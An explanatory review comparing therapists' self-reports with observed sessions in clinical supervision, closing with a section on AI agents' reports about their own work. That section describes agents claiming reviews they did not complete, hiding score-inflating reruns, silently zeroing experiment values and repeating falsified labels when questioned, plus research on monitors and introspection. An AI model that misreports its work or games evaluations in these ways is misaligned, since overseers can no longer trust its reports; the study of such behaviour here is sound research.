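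This explanation is plausible, but the contrast between the two kinds of session is weaker than it first appears. The therapists' total was 0.28 of a point too high in individual sessions and 0.18 too high in family sessions, and a gap was harder to detect in family sessions because there were fewer of them. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancelled out in the family-session total, so a supervisor who saw only that total would think the therapists had described their work well. In those sessions, they overstated their use of core relational themes by 1.10 points, more than in individual sessions, and understated family communication and attachment by 0.46.

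The study's conditions also favored accurate self-report. The therapists had volunteered, had practiced with the form, and filled it in immediately after the session. They chose which recordings to submit and may have picked sessions that went well. A trainee who describes a session to her supervisor several days later has none of these advantages, so an ICC of 0.76 is probably near the upper end of what supervisors can expect.

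### Weaker results elsewhere

Most other studies have found less agreement. Hogue, Dauber and colleagues (2019) write in *Measurement Training and Feedback System for Implementation of family-based services* that attempts to show agreement between therapists' and observers' fidelity ratings have mostly been disappointing. This was true both for clinicians whom researchers had trained to follow a treatment manual and for those in ordinary practice. Hogue also co-wrote the New York study, so this judgment does not come from an opponent of self-report. Marino and colleagues themselves cite many studies in which agreement was modest or weak and therapists usually overestimated how much they had done. Family therapists seem to be more reliable than most, for reasons that are still unclear.

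Asking the client may not solve the problem. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* collected ratings from patients, therapists and observers of how closely the therapist had followed cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on a client's thoughts and habits. Patients gave an average of 3.37 per item, therapists 2.70 and observers 2.13. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the observers had heard only one session, whereas the patients and therapists were rating the whole treatment. But even patients and therapists agreed poorly with each other, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of −0.14. Some of that disagreement may simply reflect the patients' higher marks, which can lower an ICC even when two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

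### The FACTS trial

If observation is expensive and self-report is inaccurate, a cheaper substitute for observation would be useful. The FACTS trial (Fidelity Accuracy: Comparing Three Strategies) tested three possible substitutes with clinicians who treated young people in community agencies in and around Philadelphia. The researchers recorded sessions, had trained raters score them for use of CBT techniques, and randomly assigned each clinician to one of three other ways of assessing the same sessions. *A randomized trial to identify accurate and cost-effective fidelity measurement methods* (Beidas, Maclean and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan.

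The first group filled in a questionnaire within 48 hours of the session. To give self-report a fair chance, the researchers defined every technique and provided half an hour of training with worked examples. The second group had an interview, called chart-stimulated recall, within a week. The interviewer asked the clinician to talk through the session with the client's file at hand, asked about particular techniques, and scored the answers. The third group did what the researchers called behavioral rehearsal. They also met a trained research assistant within a week, but they acted out how they had used each technique, and the assistant scored the performance.

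*A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods* (Becker-Haimes, Marcus and colleagues, 2022) included 126 clinicians and 288 clients. The questionnaire and the interview both overestimated how much CBT the clinicians had delivered. Scores from the role-plays did not differ significantly from those based on the recordings.

The interview result is the most relevant to supervision. Beidas and colleagues had expected clinicians to like the interview best because it was the most similar to the supervision they already received. Its scores were too high even though the interviewer had a list of techniques to ask about and the clinician had the file, advantages that many supervision meetings lack.

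Clinicians in the role-play group also had to remember a session from up to a week earlier, so forgetting cannot easily explain why the interview did worse. A more likely explanation is that a clinician can say "we worked on his negative thoughts" after touching on the subject for a minute, but has to do the actual work when asked to demonstrate it. The evidence for this is not conclusive, because Schriger, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?*, note that interview scores did not differ significantly from role-play scores, so the interview looks like an intermediate case. A similar average also does not establish that the role-play matched the recording in each session, just as a high correlation does not establish accuracy.

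Schriger and colleagues also looked more closely at the questionnaire group, which included 100 sessions by 36 clinicians. Observers and clinicians rated the same twelve techniques on the same scale, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extensively).

| Median score per session | Clinicians' questionnaires | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of techniques used, out of 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Highest rating for any technique | 5.0 | 3.5 |
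| Average rating of the techniques used | 3.86 | 2.63 |

A typical clinician reported using more than twice as many techniques as the observers found. This gap is far larger than the one in the New York study, although the two studies used different forms and treatments.

If every clinician exaggerated by about the same amount, a supervisor or agency could subtract that amount and still use the questionnaires to learn who was doing more CBT. Schriger and colleagues tested a version of this idea by checking whether the same facts about clinicians predicted both the questionnaire scores and the observers' ratings, and found that they did not. For every ten years of experience, clinicians reported using about 1.2 more techniques, while observers recorded about half a technique fewer. An agency that relied on the questionnaires might have sent its newest staff for extra training when the observers'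 ratings suggested that its most experienced staff needed it more. The sample is small and the researchers called the analysis exploratory, but the result counts against any simple correction.

### Where the gap comes from

Some of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. Beidas and colleagues quote an item from an older questionnaire that asks whether the therapist used "systematic desensitization", a method of gradually exposing people to what they fear. A therapist who does this without knowing the name would answer no. Broad items are also hard to answer. Almost any conversation about a family touches on trust or respect, and it is hard to say when that counts as exploring a relational theme. But unclear wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. Clinicians in the FACTS trial had definitions and examples and still overestimated, and observers in New York agreed fairly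 well on the items that gave the therapists trouble. Confusion about wording should also produce errors in both directions, but most studies find that therapists overestimate.

Forgetting explains omissions from notes better than it explains inflated ratings. *The Use of Video in Psychotherapy Supervision* draws on psychological research to argue that supervision based only on second-hand reports is limited by the therapist's memory. The students in Bonnin's study also cited tiredness and fallible memory when she asked about their errors. But the New York therapists rated their work immediately after the session, and some of their ratings were still a full point too high.

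Therapists' memories of a session may also drift towards their theory of how therapy should go, according to an argument by Spence, a critic of psychoanalytic case reports, that Creaser discusses. On this view, a therapist's idea of what she should have done makes it harder to recall what she did, and technical errors are especially easy to forget. That would fit the depression study in which the less orthodox interventions were missing from the notes. It fits the New York results less well, because the therapists there overrated some techniques but underrated their work on family communication and attachment, one of the foundations of their approach. Marino and colleagues suggest that the therapists saw this work as the background to everything they did and did not count it as a separate technique.

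Lack of skill could also contribute, since a beginner with only a rough idea of a technique may believe she has used it. But inexperience is probably not the main cause, because in the FACTS data more experienced clinicians seem to give less accurate reports. Perhaps, after years of practice, clinicians drift away from the techniques they learned but still describe their work in the same terms, though the study was not designed to test this.

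Most therapists also want to think well of their work and want others to think well of it. Bonnin's students said the wish to impress whoever read their notes might have affected what they wrote. Clinicians entered the FACTS trial either as trainees in a CBT program or because they had said they used CBT, so they may have felt some pressure to report using it. The wish to look good could explain why most of the errors are overestimates, which vague wording and forgetting don't explain. But it is hard to separate from the other causes, because a mistake it causes looks like any other on a rating form.

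### Honest errors and different viewpoints

Trainees sometimes deliberately withhold things from supervisors, but a gap between a report and a recording is not by itself evidence that they did. In all of these studies the therapists knew that a recording existed, so anyone who lied ran an obvious risk of being caught. Many of the errors also did not make the therapists look better. Someone trying to look good would be unlikely to understate the technique she used most. And when Bonnin showed her students what they had got wrong, they were surprised as well as defensive.

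These studies were not designed to distinguish deliberate exaggeration from sincere overrating, so some therapists may have exaggerated deliberately. The problem is worse in ordinary supervision when sessions are not recorded, because a supervisee who wants to hide something is less likely to be caught, and one who is honestly mistaken has no recording to check her account against.

Some clinicians and researchers object to treating the observer's score as the truth. An observer hears what the therapist said but does not know what she was trying to do, or what she and the client had discussed the week before. Creaser quotes the analyst Boesky, who compares a bare record of a session to a film of a moving car, in which the viewer can see the car turn but cannot tell why the driver turned. The objection applies particularly to individual sessions in family therapy. When a therapist asks a teenager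 how he might answer his father, she may be preparing him for a family meeting, while an observer hears only a conversation about his father. Marino and colleagues accept that some of the gap may arise this way.

Some evidence suggests that therapists' ratings also contain information that observers miss. In *A comparison of scalable routine clinical materials and observer ratings*, clinicians' checklists of what they had done in CBT were associated with later changes in their clients' depression, while observers' ratings of the same therapy were not. One possible reason is that the clinicians knew which techniques had suited the client. Another is that they rated themselves higher when a client already seemed likely to improve, in which case the checklists would reflect the client's prospects more than the therapist's technique.

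The objection is strongest when the supervisor wants to understand the therapist's purpose, which the therapist knows better than anyone listening to a tape. It is weaker as a defense of the ratings themselves, because therapists in the New York study were supposed to rate what they had delivered, not what they had intended. A therapist who gave herself credit for her intentions was answering a different question. The difference can matter a great deal to a client. A trainee who spent a session worrying that a client was suicidal may sincerely report that she assessed the risk, but if she never asked him about it, her supervisor needs to know.

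## What direct observation adds to supervision and what it misses

When a trainee says that she assessed a client's suicide risk, her supervisor can check by watching the session or playing a recording. Hardly anyone disputes that observation is a better way to find out what a therapist said and did than relying on the therapist's own account. Researchers have had more trouble showing that observation helps trainees learn or their clients improve.

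### Ways of observing a session

In live supervision, the supervisor watches the session as it happens and may send the therapist advice. *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training* (Maaß, Kühne and colleagues, 2022) describes supervisors doing this by microphone or text message. In bug-in-the-eye supervision, the supervisor types comments that appear on a screen only the therapist can see. Prompting is the only form of observation that can change the session under way. If a client says his family would manage without him and the trainee moves on to the client's homework, the supervisor can type "ask him about suicide" while the client is still in the room. But she then learns less about how the trainee would have coped alone, and to judge that she has to watch without prompting.

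A recording comes too late to help during the session, but a supervisor can stop it, replay it and score it. *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils* describes a thorough use of recordings with staff who were learning motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Every month a supervisor scored one of each staff member's recordings on a standard form, and the staff member received the scores and listened to the recording too. The two then talked by telephone for half an hour, mostly practicing with role-plays that the supervisor based on passages from the recording.

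A trainee can also treat a standard case, with an actor as the client. Every trainee then faces the same client, which makes comparisons fairer, and the actor can present a crisis that a trainee might not meet for months in a clinic. The acting can be convincing. In *Practice of therapeutic skills with memory versus video-based self-reflection* (Eisert, Kühne and colleagues, 2025), two students trained for eight hours to play clients, and raters gave them an average of 3.64 out of 4 for authenticity. But a role-play shows what a trainee can do when she knows the client is acting, and she may do less with a real client at the end of a long day.

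Interpersonal Process Recall, which the psychologist Norman Kagan developed in the 1960s, is a way to learn about thoughts that a camera can't record. A participant in a conversation watches a recording of it and pauses it to describe what she was thinking and feeling at that point. Her description is still a self-report, but the recording helps her remember and limits what she can plausibly claim.

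### What programs require and what supervisors do

Accreditors' minimums, such as APA's one direct observation per evaluation period, apply to whole training programs. Some certificates in a particular treatment also specify how to choose the sessions that are assessed. To earn the "Quality-Rated" certificate in cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, therapists must reach at least "minimal competency" in two or more randomly selected sessions, according to *Cognitive Processing Therapy*, a US government summary from the Prevention Services Clearinghouse.

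Gonsalvez, Brockman and Hill wrote in *Video feedback in CBT supervision* (2016) that experts agree on the need for direct observation and that trainees are broadly positive about video, but that supervisors still under-use it.

One reason may be that trainees don't find video more useful than their own account. Henrich, Glombiewski and Scholten (2025), in *Supervisees' evaluations of a structured video-supervision technique*, asked 24 trainees in CBT to try supervision with a structured video method, with video in the usual way, and with their own account alone. The trainees were about equally satisfied after each. Looking back, they rated the three methods differently for effort and comfort, but not for usefulness. This is a reason to expect trainees to skip video when they are busy. It is weak evidence about how useful video is to the supervisor, because trainees can't easily know what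 their own accounts left out.

### Evidence from trials

*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of supervision and combined the results of 13 of them. The table gives the estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between therapist and client. A negative figure for symptoms means that clients of the supervised therapists had fewer of them.

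| Outcome | All comparisons | Against a passive control, such as no supervision | Against another form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists' competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
| Therapeutic alliance | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |
| Clients' symptoms | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | Not significant | Not significant |

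Supervision probably makes therapists more competent than no supervision, although that estimate rests on three comparisons, and the reviewers rated the certainty of all three outcomes as very low. The last column is not a clean test of whether observation makes a difference, because several of the trials behind it compared two forms of observation, such as on-screen prompts and a video that the supervisor watched later. The intervals are also wide enough to include a fairly large benefit or a fairly large loss.

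The individual trials are more informative. In *Training Substance Abuse Clinicians in Motivational Interviewing Using Live Supervision Via Teleconferencing* (2012), Smith, Carpenter and colleagues sent 97 drug treatment counselors to a two-day workshop. They randomly assigned 32 to live supervision by teleconference, 32 to supervision from tapes and 33 to no supervision. Both supervised groups had five weekly sessions in which they practiced on actors. Raters later scored the counselors' sessions with real clients, so the trial tested whether the skills carried over to actual treatment.

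At eight and twenty weeks, counselors with live supervision scored higher than the workshop-only group on empathy (by 0.74 standard deviations) and on "spirit", a rating of how well they kept to the method's collaborative manner (by 1.01). Live and taped supervision differed less. The live group improved more in the ratio of reflections (statements that restate what the client has said) to questions, while the tape group improved more in complex reflections, which add some meaning the client only implied. A related study by Carpenter and colleagues, *"Old dogs" and new skills*, suggests that the better method depends partly on the clinician's education. Because supervisors observed the work in both the live and tape groups, the trial provides more evidence about the timing of observation than about its value.

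*Topics and techniques in clinical supervision in psychotherapy training*, a 2017 paper by Weck, Kaufmann and Witthöft, now looks too favorable to live supervision. It cited this trial and two others as evidence that live supervision was superior to less process-oriented approaches. A trial by Carmel and colleagues compared on-screen prompts with usual supervision and found only a marginally significant gain in competence. A 2016 trial by Weck and colleagues compared 19 therapists who received prompts with 23 whose supervisors watched the video afterwards. The prompted therapists did better, but according to *Empirical research in clinical supervision*, a 2019 review by Kühne and colleagues, the advantage was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for starting scores. The two groups' clients did not differ significantly either.

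Live supervision appears to teach more than practice alone. Maaß and colleagues (2024) found that it improved students' skills, as rated by observers, by at least 0.91 standard deviations. The students' ratings of their own skill showed no significant advantage over practice alone, so researchers relying only on self-report would have missed the benefit.

The most direct test of observation against verbal reports is a 2024 trial by Weck and colleagues, summarized by Eisert and colleagues. Students who had video-based supervision became no more competent than students whose supervisors heard only a verbal report. But the trainees were university students who had just one or two supervision sessions, so the result is weak evidence about a year-long placement. When Schreyer and colleagues excluded trials with fewer than three supervision sessions, the estimated effect on competence rose from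 0.47 to 0.74 and became significant.

Other trials added observation as part of a larger package. Martino and colleagues (2016) compared supervision as usual with a program for supervising motivational interviewing. This kind of program combines performance observation, feedback and coaching (Martino, Gallon and colleagues, 2008). The two groups of counselors did not differ significantly in adherence, meaning how far they used the prescribed techniques. Clients of counselors in the new program did slightly better, but they reported their own substance use on a calendar.

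Bearman and colleagues compared usual supervision with supervision that included role-play and corrective feedback. Of the 40 trainees, only those given role-play and feedback improved after the initial workshop. But the researchers measured skill in role-plays, which that group had been practicing in supervision. Dorsey and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial in ordinary clinics, *A randomized controlled trial testing supervision strategies in community mental health*. Supervisors monitored clients' symptoms and clinicians' fidelity to the treatment, and the researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to rehearse an upcoming part of the treatment as well. Coders who did not know which group a clinician was in scored recorded sessions. Rehearsal made no significant difference to adherence.

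Observation also takes time away from the rest of supervision. Monson and colleagues (2018) trained therapists in cognitive processing therapy and gave some of them consultation that included listening to excerpts from session recordings. Symptoms improved about as much for these therapists' clients as for clients of therapists who had no consultation. The researchers suggest that listening to the audio left too little time to discuss the cases.

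The evidence of benefit to clients is consistently weaker than the evidence of benefit to therapists. In one trial with 67 trainees and 114 depressed patients, independent raters watched videotaped sessions and gave some of the trainees written feedback five times during treatment. Those trainees became more competent than the others, but their patients' depression did not improve more. This may be partly because competence, as researchers measure it, is only loosely related to recovery. Schreyer and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which neither competence nor adherence was related to how patients fared, and a smaller one that found a slight link for competence alone.

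These trials tested observation as a teaching method and measured average skill and average symptoms, so they don't show that supervisors can rely on supervisees' accounts instead. Supervisors also observe to protect clients and to decide who should qualify. For those purposes, a single missed suicide assessment may be what a supervisor most needs to find, even though it would barely change an average.

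Watching oneself on video does not seem to replace a supervisor. Eisert and colleagues randomly assigned 34 psychology students to reflect on their practice sessions for four weeks, either from memory or with the video. Independent ratings showed no significant difference in how the two groups developed. The students' written reflections were mainly about what they had done well. The results may be better when a teacher watches too. Eisert and colleagues also describe a study by Lane and Gottlieb (2004) in which 60 medical students and faculty together reviewed videos of the students' interviews with patients. A week later, the students' ratings of their own work were significantly closer to the faculty's ratings. If that finding holds for therapists, observing some of a trainee's sessions could make the trainee's reports of the others more accurate.

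### Which sessions the supervisor sees

Even in well-funded research, a supervisor observes only a small part of a trainee's work. In *Comparative Effectiveness of Community-Based vs Clinic-Based Healthy Choices Motivational Intervention*, a trial with young people living with HIV, supervisors coached each health worker for half an hour a week but were required to review only one recording a month. Separate coders checked a quarter of the recordings.

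Two randomly chosen sessions are a reasonable basis for judging how an intern usually works, but a poor way to find rare mistakes, so the supervisor still depends on being told about them. An intern who sees clients for eight hours a week holds about 35 sessions a month. If a serious lapse occurs in one of them, a supervisor who reviews one session at random has about a 3% chance of hearing it. If he reviews two, he has a 75% chance (1 − 0.5²) of hearing a habit that occurs in half of all sessions, and a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of hearing one that occurs in a tenth of them.

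These figures assume that what the supervisor hears is chosen at random, but the therapist often chooses it. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* describes Swedish counselors who decided which of their sessions the supervision group would hear. In *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, practitioners at Swedish institutions for substance abuse treatment sometimes picked which parts of a session to play. Even if a recording is accurate, it is partly a self-report when the therapist has selected it, because she has decided what the supervisor will hear, much as she would in a verbal account.

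Letting trainees choose which work to show need not harm teaching. A trainee who brings the ten minutes that went wrong will get more help than one whose supervisor happens to observe an uneventful hour. For evaluation, though, it is a serious weakness, because a trainee who wants to pass has a strong reason to bring her best work. Supervisors can separate the two purposes, as in *Proficiency in Motivational Interviewing among Nurses in Child Health Services*. The nurses chose their first four sessions for supervision, and the researchers randomly sampled the parents for the next five.

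Being recorded can also change how a therapist behaves. This reactivity is hard to measure, because comparing recorded with unrecorded sessions requires some other record of the unrecorded ones. Secret recording would provide it, but would be unethical without the client's consent. The trials described here don't settle the matter, since the therapists knew they were recording the sessions that researchers scored. Reactivity can benefit the client in the recorded session if it makes a trainee ask a question she would otherwise have skipped, but it does harm if her supervisor then assumes that she asks it every time. Recording all sessions and choosing one afterwards would at least prevent her from preparing specially for the chosen session.

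Observers can also disagree about what they see. The two raters in the study by Eisert and colleagues were advanced trainees with eight hours of preparation, and at first their agreement was only fair, with an ICC below 0.60. The pandemic had moved the sessions online, so the raters saw two faces in separate windows and could not judge posture or eye contact well. The researchers had them agree on joint scores for 24 of the videos, which raised the ICC for the alliance to 0.70. A single supervisor has no second rater to compare her ratings with, and may mistake her interpretation of a tape for fact.

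### What a recording leaves out

A recording can show that a trainee never asked about suicide, but not why. To find out, the supervisor has to ask, so she again depends on the trainee's account.

Some trainees still withhold things when their supervisors review video of their sessions with them. Foskett used Interpersonal Process Recall to interview three master's students in counseling who had been supervised this way, and all three had kept things back. Foskett describes performance anxiety in all three cases, including self-consciousness and pressure to demonstrate competence, as well as avoidance. Her themes also include pride and moments of insight, so some of what went unsaid was probably harmless.

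The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether video leads trainees to withhold less. Earlier research doesn't help much. Foskett points out that the well-known surveys of nondisclosure mostly did not establish whether supervisors were using recordings, so the high figures may come from supervision with recordings, without them, or both.

Video probably mainly changes what a trainee can hide. She can hardly misdescribe an exchange that her supervisor has just watched, but she can still keep quiet about her doubts, her feelings towards the client, and anything in the parts of the recording that weren't played. Those parts may be long because, as Foskett notes, time is limited and discussing the video uses it up.

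A supervisor can learn more by stopping the recording just after the client's remark and asking the trainee what she made of it. The trainee can no longer claim that she asked the client about suicide, or that he never mentioned his family. But she might say that she was afraid of what he would say or that she thought he was only tired, and the recording is consistent with both answers.

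## What AI systems say about their own work

An AI agent's final report often describes more work than the agent did. Researchers can check an agent's report more easily than a therapist's because the agent leaves a log of its actions. In two large 2026 comparisons of reports with logs, between a third and just over half of the reports contained an unsupported claim or concealed a gap in the work. Models often, but not always, admit what they did when asked directly. They also appear to have a weak ability to report on their internal processes.

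### Final reports compared with logs

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs. The study covered five jobs and 1,140 runs. In each run, the agent had to review a set of files, write a one-page brief and say how it had scoped the review. The researchers kept the files small enough for a model to take in all at once, so agents had little reason to skip any for lack of room.

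The test for having read a file was lenient. An agent passed if a single line found only in that file appeared anywhere in its tool results. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A separate model then judged what the agent had told the user about its coverage. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed to have read everything |
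|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Misstatement was more common than withholding overall, but the proportions varied widely by model. Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the gap, while Opus 5 either admitted it or denied it. Because the agents were asked about scope, their omissions are more serious than those of a trainee who never mentions a skipped question and may only be waiting for her supervisor to raise it.

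It is unclear whether the agents knew their claims were false. Their records listed the files they had opened, but to notice a missing file they had to compare that list with the full set, which takes more effort than remembering an edit. An agent that read 215 of 221 files and claimed to have read them all may simply not have checked. That excuse is much weaker for agents that had read less than a tenth of the material, and they claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the claim seems to have had little to do with how much an agent had read. Some agents may have known the claim was false, while others may have written it because reports of this kind usually end that way, without consulting their records.

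Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because graders may prefer reports that claim completion, but they didn't test this explanation.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (76.8%), but the admission gave their users a reason to keep looking.

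Some agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. In another 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users were still better off, since misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation here, because the main agent depends on what its subagents tell it, much like the clinical supervisor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

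These rates come from demanding jobs that the researchers designed partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so they shouldn't be read as rates for everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring an everyday rate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each one with the records of the work before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

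Many of these claims were probably not lies. To classify the errors, Yang and colleagues used a different set of 339 claims, which users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% the agent overstated what its work had achieved, and in only 3.8% did it misreport whether, when or how it had done something. In one case a developer complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and announced that this would ensure they existed. The same errors came back, and only when the developer objected did the agent discover that its code discarded every instruction, because each one began with a comment. The edit was genuine, and the agent apparently did not know that it was useless. But it had no evidence that the edit worked either, and an accurate report would have said so. This resembles the therapists who had used a technique and overrated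 how much. (Deliberate lies may be underrepresented in this set, since it leaves out any claim that an agent never admitted was wrong.)

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by contrast, found that agents rarely create a false impression of success while hiding something the user would want to know. The 37% counts any unsupported claim, however small, which probably explains much of the difference. Even a low rate means many cases, though, because agents now write so much code.

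Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report for support in the log, using their list of error types. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, with few false alarms. The same model caught 59.71% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

### Omissions and misreadings

The clearest cases of withholding come from research write-ups. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialized chips. Each had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

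Both models then inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of several runs will look good even if the method does nothing. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above a typical one. While it was working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. Both models also barely acknowledged the earlier methods they had drawn on, although they had referred to those methods in their reasoning.

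Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they are unsure how far the reruns reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. But the transcripts show that both models recognized that rerunning would falsely raise their scores. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the omission, unless the models had lost track of their earlier reasoning when they wrote up the work. GPT-6 Astra, which took the test later, had probably seen the original paper in training. It searched the starting code for the method's name, then submitted a method based on that one without mentioning the source.

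Other false reports look sincere. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the step correctly, as if the file contained the correct version. It also reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of reading what was there, though they can't confirm this. Therapists may do something similar when they remember a session as closer to the textbook than it was.

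AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes another apparent misreading. A group of agents emailed charities about a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. One charity replied, and it declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal showed the charity had read and reviewed the tool, then told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The same mistake appears in its reasoning and its report, so it was probably not hiding what it believed. The error still spread because the other agents could learn what the charity thought only from Claude's report.

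### Answers to direct questions

Supervisors can reduce withholding by asking specific questions, and this seems to work with some AI models too. *ALEval*, an evaluation of whether models lie about reward hacking, gave six models 103 programming tasks from a benchmark that tempts them to exploit the tests. It then asked each model a yes-or-no question about whether it had reward hacked. Three models had cheated on more than 75% of the tasks and the other three on fewer than 5%. Five of the six admitted their cheating in over 98% of cases. *ALEval* interprets this as a sign that the models were confused about the task and had no bad intent.

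The result is encouraging, but it rests on fewer models than it seems to. At least two of the five candid models cheated on fewer than 5% of the 103 tasks, or at most five times each. The question also named the exact offense, and a user who doesn't suspect cheating would not think to ask it.

Anthropic found that some models, in simulated work at an AI lab, objected to the experiment they were supposed to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced values that the experiment depended on with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when someone asked it directly to vouch for the work. Several other models also made unauthorized changes, but disclosed them. The Gemini case resembles that of the school counseling student who hid a pupil's self-injury because she disagreed with the likely response.

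Questioning an AI system about its work can also fail to get a true account. The safety organization Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes the results. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them. The card does not give a rate for this.

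The false labels are misstatements. Inability is unlikely to explain them, because Astra produced none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. Repeating a false claim when questioned is another misstatement, and leaving it uncorrected is withholding. A supervisor who relied on the answers would have missed both.

Astra's rate is about 200 times lower than Sol's, and Astra also did better in OpenAI's own tests. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misleading the user, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often. However, Apollo had only three days for testing, and in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo believes that low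 rates of misbehavior under these conditions are not substantial evidence of how well aligned the model is.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) compared what models say in reply to a question with what they write while working out the reply, as part of a larger set of monitorability tests. After a model had answered a task, the researchers asked a follow-up question about the property they were interested in, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model still had access to the original task, its reasoning and its answer. A monitor then tried to judge what the model had done. In one version it could read the reasoning behind the follow-up reply, and in the other only the reply.

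On average across four OpenAI models, follow-up questions generally helped the monitor, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. Asking repeatedly and giving the monitor all of the new reasoning helped more, but the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the replies. OpenAI concludes that the models are not forthcoming with the user, even though they disclose more in their reasoning.

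This is fairly good evidence of withholding, because the model wrote the extra information in its reasoning just before leaving it out of its reply. Some of the difference could arise simply because a short reply contains less than the reasoning behind it. OpenAI also calls the results preliminary and tried only a few kinds of question. The results need not conflict with the near-universal admissions in *ALEval*, which asked about one conspicuous act. OpenAI's tests included subtler matters, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer, which a model may be unable to detect.

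### What a model can know about itself

An agent can report which files it opened by checking the log, which takes no special self-knowledge. Explaining why it chose an answer is harder, because the causes may lie in internal computation that leaves no text. A model can nearly always produce a plausible explanation anyway, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about reasons. Experiments on introspection therefore have to distinguish reports that depend on the model's internal state from good guesses.

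In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models' reports about their internal states by planting a state himself. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The conversation gives no clue to the concept, so a model that names it correctly is probably drawing on something internal. Trials with no injection show how often a model reports a thought that isn't there. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favorable setting. Guessing would hardly ever have produced the right word, and false alarms were very rare.

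In another experiment, closer to a supervisor's question about intent, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and offer a reason for it. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state, which is some evidence of introspection. But Lindsey had planted the intention it claimed, and the model invented the reason, so a model can evidently give a false account of its motives without hiding anything.

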